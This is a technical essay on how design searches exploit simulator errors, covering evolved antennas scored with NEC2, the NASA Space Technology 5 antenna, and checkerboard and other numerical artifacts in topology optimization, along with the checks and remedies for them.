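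In another experiment, Linden described each antenna as a branching tree of short wires, with no rule against crossing. The goal was a feed with a beam 60 degrees wide for the Arecibo radio telescope. Two of the winners look like tangled brushwood, and he reports a peak gain of 20.7 dBi. (The unit dBi compares the power sent in one direction with that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions.) He thought the wires almost certainly touched where NEC2 doesn't allow it, and he called the high gains "in all likelihood false".

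A rough calculation supports him. Gain measures how tightly an antenna concentrates its power. A beam 60 degrees across in both directions covers about 1/11 of the full sphere, so its gain can be about 11 times that of the ideal antenna, or 10.6 dBi. A gain of 20.7 dBi is a factor of 117, which needs a beam only about 19 degrees across. If the beam was close to the intended width, the reported gain was around ten times too high.

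The hobbyist jtklenke (2020), in *Generalized Antenna Algorithm*, ran into similar trouble while evolving an antenna for 108 to 400 megahertz. The search tried to minimize the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), which measures how much of the signal bounces back from the antenna into the cable. A perfect match has a VSWR of 1, and lower values are impossible. For some shapes the simulator nevertheless returned negative ones. The standard formula shows how this happens. For an antenna of impedance *Z* on a 50-ohm cable,

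$$\Gamma = \frac{Z - 50}{Z + 50}, \qquad \text{VSWR} = \frac{1 + |\Gamma|}{1 - |\Gamma|}.$$

An impedance of −25 ohms gives Γ = −3 and a VSWR of −2, so a search for the lowest VSWR would rank an antenna with that impedance above a perfect one. A negative resistance would mean that the antenna feeds power into the transmitter, which a piece of wire can't do. jtklenke checked for negative resistance and for the simulator's error codes, and gave any shape that produced either a very bad score.

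This works, but Linden recommends making the penalty larger for worse violations, to guide the search back toward valid designs. He prefers, though, to use an encoding that can't represent an invalid antenna at all.

These cases establish that NEC2 can predict good performance for bad geometry, and Linden's trees are a plausible example of a search that found such geometry. The evidence that it did is thin, consisting of Linden's judgement of two preliminary designs. These would have been very hard to build, and no measurement confirms the size of the error.

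### Checking the energy balance

Antenna engineers have a cheap test for this kind of error, the average gain test. A lossless antenna has to radiate exactly the power that it receives. NEC2 calculates the two quantities separately, the input power *P*ᵢₙ from the voltage and current at the feed, and the radiated power *P*ᵣₐ𝒹 from the pattern far away. The gain *G* in each direction is defined relative to the input power, so its average over the whole sphere is

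$$\bar{G} = \frac{1}{4\pi}\int G \, d\Omega = \frac{P_{\text{rad}}}{P_{\text{in}}},$$

which should be 1. Above a perfect ground, all the power goes into the upper half of the sphere, so the average over that half should be 2. The user has to make the wires perfectly conducting for the test, since real losses would also change the ratio.

If the average gain in free space comes out as 2, half the radiated power in the simulation is spurious, and every gain is 3 decibels too high. Dividing the gains by the average often gives a fair estimate of the true gains. This explains Linden's observation that crossing wires may make the computed gain badly wrong while leaving the directivity roughly right. Directivity describes the shape of the pattern relative to the radiated power, so an error in the input power doesn't affect it.

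A search can apply the test to every candidate and reject those whose average is off by more than a few percent. The test needs the radiation pattern in all directions, but computing extra directions takes little time once the program has solved for the currents. A simulation can pass the test and still be wrong, because errors in the currents can leave the average correct.

A second check is to change the number of segments and rerun the simulation. The built antenna has no segments, so any real performance should persist. Following Jakobi's method, the search itself could divide the antenna slightly differently at every test, although the limits on segment length leave only a modest range.

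### When a wrong simulation is good enough

Linden pointed out that a genetic algorithm only needs a simulator to rank candidates correctly, so a fast, rough simulator is often a better choice than a more accurate one.

He evolved crooked antennas, each made of several wires joined end to end, to cover the whole sky evenly from above a metal ground plane. The simulated ground plane was infinite, but the real one was a square 1.2 metres on a side, and reflections from its edges added ripples to the pattern. Above 10 degrees of elevation, one antenna's signal varied by about 1 decibel in the simulation and about 5 decibels when measured. A simulation of the finite ground plane put the peaks and valleys in the right places, but it took more than 24 hours, so a search of around 3,750 simulations would have taken ten years.

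Modelling the ground plane as infinite caused a large error, but the error was similar for every candidate, so it barely changed their ranking. The error from crossing wires affects only some candidates and moves them to the top. The harm an error does depends far more on how much it varies between designs than on its average size.

Linden's simulations matched reality better for Yagis, antennas with a row of parallel rods like those on rooftops. His evolved Yagis had about 1 decibel more gain than conventional ones, and measurements confirmed the improvement. A Yagi's rods can't tangle, and he was comparing two antennas of the same kind.

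### The antenna for Space Technology 5

The best-known evolved antenna flew on NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, whose three satellites, each about 25 kilograms, measured the effects of solar activity on the Earth's magnetic surroundings. Linden, Hornby and colleagues report that the antenna had to fit into a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide and weigh less than 165 grams. Its VSWR had to be under 1.2 at the transmitting frequency of 8,470 megahertz and under 1.5 at the receiving frequency of 7,209 megahertz, and its gain had to be at least 0 dBic (the "c" stands for circular polarization) at every angle between 40 and 80 degrees from the axis.

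Each candidate in their system was a small program for bending wire. The command *forward* added a piece of wire of a given length, and three *rotate* commands changed the direction of the next piece. The commands formed a tree, so an arm could branch. The program built one arm inside a quarter of the available space and then copied it into the other three quarters. The four arms could therefore never cross one another, although this rule did not prevent an arm from crossing itself.

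The score, which the search minimized, was a product of three penalties:

$$F = \text{vswr} \times \text{gain}_{\text{error}} \times \text{gain}_{\text{outlier}}$$

The search minimized a product of three factors, based on the VSWR, the shortfall in gain, and the number of directions in which the gain was below the minimum. Linden had warned in his thesis that one factor close to zero can make such a product small even when the others are bad. The team gave no extra reward for reducing the VSWR below 1.1, which limits this problem for the VSWR factor.

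A prototype had passed much of its testing when NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit. The satellites now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic within 40 degrees of the axis. An antenna with four identical arms radiates nothing directly along the axis, so the team switched to a single arm. It also banned branches because it had found branching antennas hard to build precisely enough. The ban must also have helped the simulation, since it removed the joints where several wires meet close together.

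The revised gain penalty had a safety margin. For most angles the target was 2 dBic, although the requirement was at most 0. With gain *g* in decibels, the penalty before weighting was

$$p(g) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g \ge 2,\\ 2 - g & \text{if } 0 \le g < 2,\\ 2 + 3\,(0 - g) & \text{if } g < 0. \end{cases}$$

A gain of 1 incurs a penalty of 1 point, and a gain of −1 incurs 5. An antenna that reaches the target in simulation can lose 2 decibels, more than a third of its power in that direction, to simulator error and inaccurate bending and still meet the requirement. The margin has the effect of correcting for simulator error, though the team doesn't present it that way. Another new term penalized uneven gain around the axis, because the satellites would spin at about 40 turns a minute.

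Changing the software and evolving the new antenna took less than a month. The antenna met the requirements when measured in an echo-free chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, and the satellites launched on 22 March 2006. According to Linden and colleagues, the antenna was the first evolved hardware in space.

A contractor had designed a conventional antenna for the original orbit, with four wires wound in a helix. The satellite carries two antennas, and on a mock-up of it, a pair of the contractor's was 38% efficient. Pairing one of the contractor's with an evolved antenna raised the efficiency to 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%. *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) covers both algorithms that the team used for the first requirements. One built antennas from commands, and the other from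 a plain list of numbers. In their summary, Hornby and colleagues write that the best antenna from each algorithm outperformed the contractor's, though the team has elsewhere called the evolved antennas only comparable to it.

The chamber tests compared the antenna with its specification, which tests the simulator less strictly than comparing measured and predicted patterns. The same group made that comparison for a later design, an antenna element for NASA's TDRS-C communications satellite, and found that the laboratory results matched the simulation well. The element was a Yagi with crossed rods, and the search chose only its height, spacing and sizes, each within a range that the engineers considered reasonable. The search therefore had few ways to reach a geometry that the simulator handles badly.

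Both successes depended on people who knew the simulator's limits and kept the search within them. This left fewer designs to choose from. Linden's trees could take far more shapes than a single bent wire, and some of those shapes might have made excellent antennas.

### Antennas scored by measurement

Linden also evolved antennas on real hardware, using computer-controlled switches to join or separate pieces of metal. The score was the strength of a received signal. Such a system has no segments, and two crossing wires either touch or don't, so the search can't exploit NEC2's errors.

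The search can exploit the room instead. If a filing cabinet reflects the signal towards the antenna, the search will find a shape that uses the reflection, much as Layzell's circuits used the emissions of nearby PCs. This is a fault only if the antenna has to work elsewhere. It is an advantage for an antenna that stays on the same vehicle or beside the same metal structure, because surrounding structures are very hard to allow for by hand, as Linden and colleagues note.

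Measurement also gives less information per test than simulation. A single reading of signal strength covers one direction and one frequency, whereas NEC2 computes the whole pattern in one run. The team would have had to turn every candidate for the Space Technology 5 antenna through hundreds of positions in an echo-free chamber to score it by measurement.

### Radio-frequency chips

Automatic design has since moved from bent wires to the metal patterns on chips. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton divides a small area into a grid of squares, each with or without metal, and searches for patterns that guide high-frequency signals as desired. Fully simulating every pattern would take too long, so the group trained a neural network to predict the results. In 2024 the group reported measurements of chips it had designed this way and manufactured. Many of the patterns look random and unlike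 anything an engineer would draw.

The neural network is a surrogate model, like the one trained on the dopant device, but its training data came from a simulator that has its own errors. A full simulation of the winning design reveals the network's errors and adds little computation, because it runs only once. It can't reveal the simulator's errors, which is why the measurements on finished chips matter.

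Designs made from grids of metal squares have a problem similar to that of crossing wires. When two squares touch only at a corner, a simulator may treat them as connected although the manufactured chip has a tiny gap between them, or treat them as separate although they are connected on the chip. The difference can have a large effect on a high-frequency signal. Designers can ban corner contacts or add enough metal at the corner to ensure a connection.

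## Why a finite element model rewards checkerboard structures

A finite element program can greatly overestimate the stiffness of a checkerboard pattern, in which solid squares touch only at their corners. A search for stiff load-bearing structures may therefore fill whole regions with the pattern. This error is simple enough to calculate by hand, unlike stray coupling on a chip.

### The compliance problem

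In the standard problem, an engineer specifies a region, its supports, the loads and the amount of material, and the program looks for the stiffest structure. It divides the region into *N* elements and gives each one a density *ρ*ᵢ between almost 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). The task is then

$$\min_{\rho}\; C = F^{T}u \quad \text{subject to} \quad K(\rho)\,u = F, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\rho_i \le V, \qquad 0 < \rho_{\min} \le \rho_i \le 1.$$

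Here *C* is the compliance, *v*ᵢ is the volume of element *i*, and *V* is the limit on material. As before, *F* lists the loads, *u* lists the displacements, and *K* is the stiffness of the joined elements.

Engineers usually want every element to be either solid or empty, but gradients work only with variables that can change a little at a time. The SIMP method (Solid Isotropic Material with Penalization) therefore allows intermediate densities and makes them poor value. Koga, Koga and Homma (2013), in *Checkerboard Problem to Topology Optimization of Continuum Structures*, give the usual formula for an element's stiffness:

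$$E(\rho_i) = E_{\min} + \rho_i^{\,p}\,(E_0 - E_{\min}).$$

*E*₀ is the stiffness of the solid material. *E*ₘᵢₙ is a tiny stiffness for empty elements, without which the equations might have no unique solution. The power *p* is typically 3. A half-dense element then uses half the material of a solid one but has only about an eighth of its stiffness, so it is generally better to gather the material into fewer, solid elements.

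The gradient is cheap to compute:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial \rho_i} = -\,p\,\rho_i^{\,p-1}(E_0 - E_{\min})\; u_i^{T}k_0\,u_i,$$

where *u*ᵢ lists the displacements of the element's corners and *k*₀ is the stiffness matrix of an element with unit stiffness. One solution for *u* gives all *N* derivatives. Every time the program moves material, it relies on the model's calculation of how much each element deforms.

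### How the patterns appear

Koga and colleagues optimized a cantilever, a beam fixed at one end, on a grid of 80 by 40 square elements. The load acted at the middle of the free end, and the material could fill 40% of the region. Checkerboards spread over much of the structure, especially where the shear stress was high. The computed compliance, which the program was minimizing, was slightly lower than in a second run that used a filter to average the gradient over neighbouring elements and produced no checkerboards.

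In 1995, Díaz and Sigmund compared checkerboards with uniformly distributed material and found that the finite element model gave the checkerboards an artificially high stiffness. Jog and Haber developed a separate test for such patterns a year later. In *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (1998), Sigmund and Petersson concluded from both papers that checkerboards are "due to bad numerical modelling". They wrote that people had earlier thought the patterns were some kind of optimal microstructure. This was a reasonable guess, because replacing large holes with more, smaller ones generally makes a structure more efficient for the same amount of material.

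*HoneyTop90* (2022) compares a standard program that uses square elements with one that uses hexagonal elements. Without a filter, the square elements produced checkerboards in a beam, on grids of both 90 by 30 and 180 by 60 elements, while the hexagonal elements produced none. In a honeycomb grid, two elements that touch always share a whole edge, so they can't meet only at a corner. Hexagonal elements also differ from squares in other ways, such as having six nodes, so the comparison supports the view that corner contacts cause checkerboards but doesn't isolate them as the cause.

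### A checkerboard that conducts heat

The error is easiest to calculate for heat conduction, where each node has one temperature instead of two displacements. The equations have the same form, with conductivity in place of stiffness.

A large checkerboard has squares of side *h* that alternate between conductivity 1 (solid) and 0.001 (empty). Each square is a single four-node element. The temperature rises from left to right by an average of one degree per unit length. If it rises perfectly evenly, it equals the horizontal position *x* everywhere.

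The finite element method requires the heat flow to balance at each node, but only as a weighted average over the four squares around it. For an evenly rising temperature, the imbalance at a node is

$$\frac{h}{2}\Bigl[(k_{\text{upper left}} + k_{\text{lower left}}) - (k_{\text{upper right}} + k_{\text{lower right}})\Bigr].$$

In a checkerboard, each side of the node has one solid and one empty square, so the imbalance is (*h*/2)(1.001 − 1.001) = 0. The evenly rising temperature therefore solves the finite element equations exactly. The heat flow is 1 in the solid squares and 0.001 in the empty ones, so the computed conductivity is their average, 0.5005.

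Real heat could not flow this way. At the right-hand edge of a solid square, it would meet an empty square that conducts only a thousandth as well, so it would have to crowd into the corners, where the next solid squares begin. The model's temperatures are correct at the corners, by symmetry, but wrong between them, because a four-node element makes the temperature vary linearly along each edge.

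The true conductivity follows from a symmetry of two-dimensional heat flow. Rotating every arrow in a map of steady heat flow by 90 degrees gives the temperature gradient of another conduction problem, and rotating the original temperature gradient the same way gives the heat flow of that new problem. Each conductivity *k* becomes 1/*k* in the new problem, so the overall conductivity *k*\* becomes 1/*k*\*. *Diagram technique for perturbation theory calculations of the effective conductivity* notes that this duality holds only in two dimensions.

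For the checkerboard, the new conductivities are 1 and 1,000. Multiplying both by 0.001 gives 0.001 and 1, which is the original checkerboard shifted by one square. The two overall conductivities must therefore be equal:

$$\frac{0.001}{k^*} = k^*, \qquad k^* = \sqrt{0.001} \approx 0.032.$$

This is the geometric mean of the two conductivities. Keller and Dykhne discovered the general result, and *On Effective Conductivity on Z^d Lattice* calls it one of very few exact solutions of this kind. Van Siclen (2020) derives the checkerboard's conductivity from the same symmetry in *Effective conductivity of the infinite checkerboard and its higher-dimension analogs*.

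The model's value is about 16 times too high. It is also higher than any real microstructure could achieve. The Hashin–Shtrikman bound, a standard limit, caps the conductivity of a half-solid mixture of these two materials at about 0.33 if the mixture conducts equally in all directions.

Dividing each square into four smaller elements lets the temperature profile bend somewhat along the edges. Solving the equations by hand for this finer mesh gives 0.314, which is still about ten times too high.

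### Why the optimizer moves towards the checkerboard

With *p* = 3, uniform material of half density has a conductivity of 0.5³ = 0.125, or 0.126 with the small minimum conductivity included. The checkerboard is therefore about four times as conductive as the uniform material in the model, when it is really about a quarter as conductive.

The optimizer doesn't have to jump from one to the other. It can make alternate squares slightly denser and the rest slightly lighter, without changing the amount of material. Both results above hold for a checkerboard of any two conductivities, so they also cover the steps in between:

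| Densities of alternate squares | Conductivity in the model | True conductivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.141 | 0.119 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.220 | 0.084 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.366 | 0.038 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.501 | 0.032 |

Each step improves the score but makes the plate worse. A gradient method needs steady improvement in the score, so it easily continues the pattern once a small irregularity has started it.

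The preference for checkerboards comes from the penalty and the crude element together. At *p* = 1, the model gives every row of the table the same conductivity, 0.5005, so the checkerboard gains nothing. At *p* = 3, the penalty makes intermediate densities conduct poorly for the material they use. The checkerboard avoids this penalty and, in the model, still conducts as well as an even spread of unpenalized material.

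The node equation also explains why the pattern is a checkerboard. The imbalance at a node depends only on the total conductivity on each side, and in a checkerboard these totals are equal everywhere. More generally, according to Sigmund and Petersson, if the density is constant in each element, each element needs enough nodes for the displacements to respond to the pattern of densities. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) also attributes checkerboards to the artificial stiffness of simple elements, which it connects to the failure of a mathematical stability condition (the inf-sup condition). Koga and colleagues point out that calculations of slow viscous flow with similar elements produce checkerboards in the pressure for the same reason.

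### The computed compliance is too low by the squared error

A checkerboard is an extreme case of a general result. For a given design, *u* is the exact solution and *u*ₕ is the finite element solution. The work that the loads do through a displacement *v* is *ℓ*(*v*), and *a*(*v*, *w*) is the symmetric energy product of the structure, so *a*(*v*, *v*) is twice the strain energy of *v*. The exact solution satisfies *a*(*u*, *v*) = *ℓ*(*v*) for every allowed displacement *v*. The finite element solution satisfies *a*(*u*ₕ, *v*ₕ) = *ℓ*(*v*ₕ) only for displacements *v*ₕ that the elements can represent.

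Subtracting one equation from the other gives *a*(*u* − *u*ₕ, *v*ₕ) = 0. This is Galerkin orthogonality, and it means that the error is perpendicular, in the energy product, to everything the elements can represent. The true compliance *C* and the computed compliance *C*ₕ are then related as follows:

$$\begin{aligned} C &= \ell(u) = a(u,u)\\ &= a(u_h,u_h) + 2\,a(u-u_h,\,u_h) + a(u-u_h,\,u-u_h)\\ &= C_h + \lVert u-u_h\rVert_a^2. \end{aligned}$$

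The middle term is zero because *u*ₕ is a displacement that the elements can represent. The last term is the squared energy norm of the error. The result has the form of Pythagoras's theorem, with the exact solution as the longest side.

Pimanov and Oseledets (2017), in *Regularization of topology optimization problem by the FEM a posteriori error estimator*, present this as a new interpretation of classical theory. Since *C*ₕ = *C* − ‖*u* − *u*ₕ‖², a program can lower the computed compliance by reducing the true compliance or by increasing the error. In the earlier notation, the score is −*C*ₕ and the true performance is −*C*, so the error *e(x)* equals ‖*u* − *u*ₕ‖² and is never negative.

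If one unit of heat flows through each unit of width of the conducting checkerboard, the compliance per unit area is the inverse of the conductivity. The model gives 1/0.5005 = 2.0, while the true value is 1/0.0316 = 31.6. The squared error is the difference, 29.6, which is about 94% of the true compliance.

The identity means that a computed compliance is always a best case. The error isn't large in every optimized structure, though. A design with smooth, thick members may have both a low compliance and a small error.

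### When the identity holds

The proof covers many common structural and thermal problems, but it needs several conditions:

- The score must be the work done by the same loads that deform the structure. For other linear scores, such as the displacement of an unloaded point, the error can have either sign. Pimanov and Oseledets (2017), in *Robust topology optimization using a posteriori error estimator*, give the formula *a*(*u* − *u*ₕ, *z*), where *z* is the exact solution with the score in place of the load.
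- The equations must be linear, with a symmetric and positive energy. Linear elasticity and steady heat conduction qualify, but permanent bending and large deflections don't.
- The supports must hold the displacement or temperature at zero. If the engineer prescribes a non-zero value instead and applies no other load, the computed energy is too high rather than too low. The structure still appears too stiff, as in the conduction example with its prescribed temperature rise.
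- The elements must join without gaps or overlaps, and the program must evaluate the integrals and solve the equations accurately. Some element types deliberately break these rules, and the computed compliance may then fall on either side of the true one.

"True" here means the exact solution of the same equations for the same design. The identity does not account for a missing load or a faulty weld, and it assumes that half-dense material really behaves according to the SIMP formula.

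### Checking a good score on finer meshes

Pimanov and Oseledets tested how much one checkerboard's score depended on the mesh. They modelled a square plate that generated heat evenly and had its edges held at zero temperature. Half of the plate had a conductivity of 1 and the other half 0.001. The search used 8,192 triangular elements and produced a typical checkerboard with an apparently good score.

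They then kept the design unchanged and divided every triangle into four, four times over:

| Number of elements | Computed compliance | Estimated squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.076172 | 0.036238 |
| 32,768 | 0.085991 | 0.039276 |
| 131,072 | 0.092229 | 0.039037 |
| 524,288 | 0.096589 | 0.038344 |
| 2,097,152 | 0.100262 | 0.037426 |

Each mesh can represent every temperature pattern that the previous one could, so the identity implies that the computed compliance cannot fall as the mesh is refined. With 256 times as many elements, it was 32% higher than the original score, and the last refinement still added almost 4%. The original score was therefore at least 24% below the true compliance.

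The remaining error is hard to estimate. The last increase was 84% as large as the one before. If that ratio held for every later increase, the value would settle near 0.12. If the ratio were 95%, the value would settle near 0.17, more than twice the original score.

The estimated error in the last column comes mainly from the jumps in heat flow between neighbouring elements. It barely changed, which was a correct sign that refinement was not solving the problem, but it can't be used to measure the remaining error. Li (2026), in *Locally computable error estimators for conforming approximations of interface problems*, proves that no estimate calculated from nearby elements alone can stay accurate at checkerboard corners as the contrast between the materials grows.

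Li's proof compares two plates that are identical near such a corner. In one plate the conductive squares reach the cold boundary, while in the other they stop short of it. Li chooses the load so that the simple elements compute a temperature of zero everywhere in both. A local error estimate must therefore be the same for both plates, even though the ratio of their true errors grows at least as fast as the fourth root of the contrast.

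The refinement table also has no other design to compare with the checkerboard, so it can't show that the search missed a better one. The second paper by Pimanov and Oseledets compares the checkerboard with a design from a search that added a penalty for estimated error, for a plate of 64 by 64 squares with 40% material. On the original mesh, the checkerboard had the lower compliance, 4.57 against 4.63 (in units of 10⁻⁵). On a mesh of 512 by 512 elements, the checkerboard's compliance was 5.25 and the other design's was 4.76, which made the checkerboard 10% worse.

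Although the checkerboard was overrated, it still had lower compliance on both meshes than a third design, which came from a search with a strong filter. The third design's compliance was 6.24 on the coarse mesh and 6.45 on the fine one.

### Why refinement helps so slowly

Pimanov and Oseledets attribute the slow convergence to the many corners where two solid elements touch, since the temperature gradient is infinite there.

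Let *r* be the distance from the corner, and measure the angle *θ* from the centre line of each square. A temperature of the form *r*^α cos(*αθ*) satisfies the heat equation in one solid square, with the opposite sign in the other, and *B r*^α sin(*αθ*) satisfies it in the empty squares between them. The edges are at an angle of π/4 from the centre lines. The temperature and the heat flow must both match there:

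$$\cos\frac{\pi\alpha}{4} = B\sin\frac{\pi\alpha}{4}, \qquad R\,\sin\frac{\pi\alpha}{4} = B\cos\frac{\pi\alpha}{4},$$

where *R* is the ratio of the two conductivities. Dividing the second equation by the first removes *B* and gives

$$R = \cot^2\frac{\pi\alpha}{4}.$$

*Why the Kellogg Mesh Is Radial* (Zhang, 2026) gives this formula for a classic test problem with one such corner. At a ratio of 1,000, *α* is about 0.04. The temperature difference between the two solid squares must reach zero at the point where they meet, but it falls slowly on the way there. At a millionth of the original distance from the corner, 57% of the difference remains. An element of ordinary size can't represent such a sudden drop over the remaining distance.

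In theory, the squared error on a uniform mesh shrinks in proportion to *h*^(2α), where *h* is the element size. Halving *h* reduces the squared error by only about 5% here, compared with 75% for a smooth solution. Halving the squared error would take about 30 million times as many elements. These figures are for square elements, so they are only a rough guide to the triangular elements in the refinement experiment.

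An engineer can also refine the mesh only near the corners. Zhang proves that the energy density around a corner depends only on the distance from it, so the ideal mesh gets finer towards the corner. Earlier studies that Zhang reviews used this kind of mesh to recover the normal rate of convergence for a single corner with a ratio of about 161. A checkerboard can have thousands of corners, and Pimanov and Oseledets report that a popular finite element package failed on checkerboards even with adaptive refinement.

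This failure is unsurprising, given how small the elements would need to be. At a ratio of 1,000, the energy within a distance *r* of a corner is proportional to *r*^0.08. For the smallest elements to contain only a tenth of that energy, they would have to be about 4 × 10⁻¹³ times as wide as the square. In a one-centimetre square, that is far smaller than an atom.

Switching to another standard method may not show which answer is correct either. *Distinct Numerical Solutions for Elliptic Cross-Interface Problems* (2024) compared finite elements with finite differences, which approximate the equations at the points of a grid. The two methods gave different solutions for materials with large jumps in conductivity at crossing boundaries, and the paper suggests that the severe singularities may be responsible.

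Even the exact solution describes a structure that nobody can manufacture, because two real squares can't meet at a single point. A small bridge of material between them would let more heat through than the ideal corner, and a small gap would let through less. A built checkerboard's performance would therefore depend heavily on manufacturing details that the density variables don't describe.

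## Other numerical artifacts in structural optimization and how to prevent them

Numerical models can mislead topology optimization in ways other than checkerboards. Some errors, like checkerboards, make a bad design look good. Errors that make a good design look bad are harder to notice because the search avoids that design.

### Hinges made of a single node

A compliant mechanism is a single piece of material that moves by bending, such as a gripper whose jaws close under air pressure. According to *SoRoTop* (2024), mechanisms designed by topology optimization typically contain places where two solid regions meet at a single node. In the model, the regions can rotate about this node without resistance, yet the node transmits force between them.

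A real hinge needs a neck of material. For a neck of thickness *t*, length *L* and depth *b*, made of material with stiffness *E*, the resistance to stretching and to bending is

$$k_{\text{stretch}} = \frac{E\,b\,t}{L}, \qquad k_{\text{bend}} = \frac{E\,b\,t^3}{12L}.$$

Halving the thickness makes the neck eight times as easy to bend but also twice as easy to stretch. A neck thin enough to turn almost freely therefore transmits force poorly and may break. *Topological synthesis of fluidic pressure-actuated robust compliant mechanisms* (2021) warns that, for this reason, the fabricated mechanism may perform worse than the computed one.

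The visible sign is two regions touching only at a corner where the mechanism bends. To test such a contact, an engineer can replace it with the thinnest neck the workshop can make, put several elements across the neck's thickness, and recompute the movement. Refining the original mesh is a weaker test because the regions still meet at one node, where the solution converges very slowly.

### False vibration modes in empty regions

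Engineers often want to raise a structure's lowest natural frequency so that it doesn't resonate with a motor. Natural frequency is proportional to the square root of stiffness divided by mass. Under the SIMP formula with *p* = 3, stiffness falls with the cube of the density *ρ*, but mass falls only in proportion to *ρ*. Ignoring the tiny minimum stiffness, the frequency of a low-density region relative to the same region in solid material is

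$$\sqrt{\rho^3/\rho} = \rho.$$

Suppose a region would vibrate at 1,000 Hz if it were solid. At a density of 0.05 it vibrates at 50 Hz in the model, although it represents empty space. If the structure's real lowest frequency is 100 Hz, the program returns 50 Hz instead, and the optimizer may reject a good design. *Dissipation Dilution-Driven Topology Optimization for Maximizing the Q Factor of Nanomechanical Resonators* (2024) describes a related case, in which compressive forces in empty regions produced false modes. When these modes appeared, the score dropped sharply, and they could lead the optimizer to a poor local optimum.

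Making the empty material weaker may not help, because the frequency doesn't change if stiffness and mass shrink by the same factor. In *Maximization of Neumann eigenvalues* (2022), false modes persisted under a simple interpolation even when the value for empty space was very small. A common remedy is to make mass fall faster than stiffness at low densities. *Sharp-interface limit of a multi-phase spectral shape optimization problem for elastic structures* (2023) explains that the false modes may still exist, but their frequencies become too high to matter. In the example, a mass proportional to *ρ*⁶ would move the false mode from 50 Hz to about 89,000 Hz.

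An animation of a false mode shows the empty region moving while the structure stays nearly still. *Revisiting element removal for density-based structural topology optimization* (2020) makes this check numerically, counting a mode as artificial if more than half of its strain energy is in elements with a density below 0.1. Deleting the empty elements and repeating the calculation is a more decisive test.

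False modes also occur in buckling calculations. *Finite Strain Topology Optimization with Nonlinear Stability Constraints* (2023) compares a column meshed on its own with the same column surrounded by nearly empty elements, and the false modes appear only in the second model. But a mode confined to a small area can be genuine. *Towards solving large scale topology optimization problems with buckling constraints* (2019) found local buckling in solid parts of finished black-and-white designs, so an engineer should check whether a local mode's energy is in solid or nearly empty elements before dismissing it.

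### Stress limits that prevent the removal of material

An engineer may also require the stress to stay below a limit everywhere. The program usually calculates the stress that solid material would have at the local strain. As an element's density approaches zero, its neighbours still stretch it, so this stress does not approach zero. The limit applies until the element is completely gone, then suddenly stops applying. *Stress-constrained continuum topology optimization* (2016) traces the discovery of this problem to trusses, where it can stop an optimizer from removing a bar.

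The usual remedy is to relax the limit at low densities. *Large scale three-dimensional manufacturing tolerant stress-constrained topology optimization* (2020) multiplies the stress by

$$f(\rho) = \frac{\rho}{\varepsilon(1-\rho)+\rho}, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.2.$$

In the invented example below, the stress in a bar rises from 0.9 to 1.2 times the limit as the optimizer thins it.

| Density of the bar | Stress divided by the limit | Relaxed value |
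|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 1.17 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 1.20 | 0.06 |

Without relaxation, the optimizer can't thin the bar past a density of about 0.67, even if removing the bar would make the structure lighter and keep it safe. Relaxation allows every intermediate step. *Elastoplastic inherent strain-based topology optimization for residual stress reduction* (2026) still needs a similar correction, called qp relaxation.

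If the optimizer keeps thinning a bar but never removes it, the stress formula may be blocking an improvement. Analysing the structure without the bar can confirm this. If the lighter structure meets every limit, the formula was preventing the bar's removal. Relaxing the stress constraint also introduces an error, because it understates the stress in partly dense elements, so the final analysis should use solid material and the original limit.

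### Flow through solid walls

Topology optimization can also shape channels for fluids. *On the Calculation of the Brinkman Penalization Term in Density-Based Topology Optimization* (2023) traces the first such optimization to Borrvall and Petersson in 2003. The standard method represents solid material as a porous substance that strongly resists flow, but because the resistance is finite, some fluid leaks through the walls.

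*A detailed introduction to density-based topology optimisation of fluid flow problems* (2022) tests this with an obstacle that contains a closed cavity. At the highest permeability, a significant amount of fluid passed through the obstacle. With a permeability 10,000 times lower, the leak was much smaller, but the pressure in the cavity was still wrong, roughly midway between the high and low pressures on the obstacle's surface. Lowering the permeability slows the flow but doesn't correct the pressure, because the pressure pattern inside a uniform porous material depends mainly on the pressures at its surface.

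This pressure barely affects a design scored on the energy the fluid loses. It can matter a great deal if the fluid also bends the structure, because the model then applies a false load to the cavity walls.

Very high resistance can also make the search harder. If resistance falls in proportion to the amount of fluid in an element, a half-fluid element still has half the maximum resistance. For a given pressure difference, it lets through only twice as much fluid as a solid element, so starting a new channel brings little immediate benefit.

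An engineer can detect leakage by plotting the velocity inside the solid regions. The decisive test is to remove these regions from the mesh, treat their surfaces as impermeable walls, and recompute the flow.

### Why finer meshes produce finer structures

When an engineer repeats an optimization on a finer mesh, the result often has more and thinner members. This mesh dependence can occur even if every stiffness calculation is exact, so it is not necessarily a solver error.

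A structure with many small holes can be stiffer than one with a few large holes, so if nothing limits their size, the optimizer can keep improving the design by making the holes smaller. The continuous problem may then have no best design, just as there is no smallest positive number. Bourdin (2001), in *Filters in topology optimization*, explains that each finite mesh can have a solution, but that these solutions don't converge to one shape as the mesh gets finer.

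The refinement test described earlier changes only the analysis mesh. It distinguishes mesh dependence from a checkerboard because a fine structure that really is stiff keeps its good score. Elements that prevent checkerboards don't remove mesh dependence. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* notes that members keep getting thinner even with such elements.

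*Quasi-Arithmetic Filters for Topology Optimization* (Hägg, 2016) describes two ways to make such a problem solvable. One is to enlarge the set of allowed designs to include the infinitely fine mixtures. The other is to restrict the set, for example by setting a minimum member size, which is usually more practical if somebody has to build the result.

### What each remedy changes

| Remedy | What it changes | Effect on corner contacts | Effect on mesh dependence |
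|---|---|---|---|
| Finer analysis mesh or higher-order elements | Evaluator | Reduces the false reward | None |
| Density filter or perimeter limit | Allowed designs | Suppresses checkerboards | Prevents ever finer structures |
| Penalty on estimated error | Score | Removed checkerboards in tests | Not a general remedy |
| Eroded and dilated versions | Required performance | Discourages hinges that erosion would cut | Controlled by the filter used with it |

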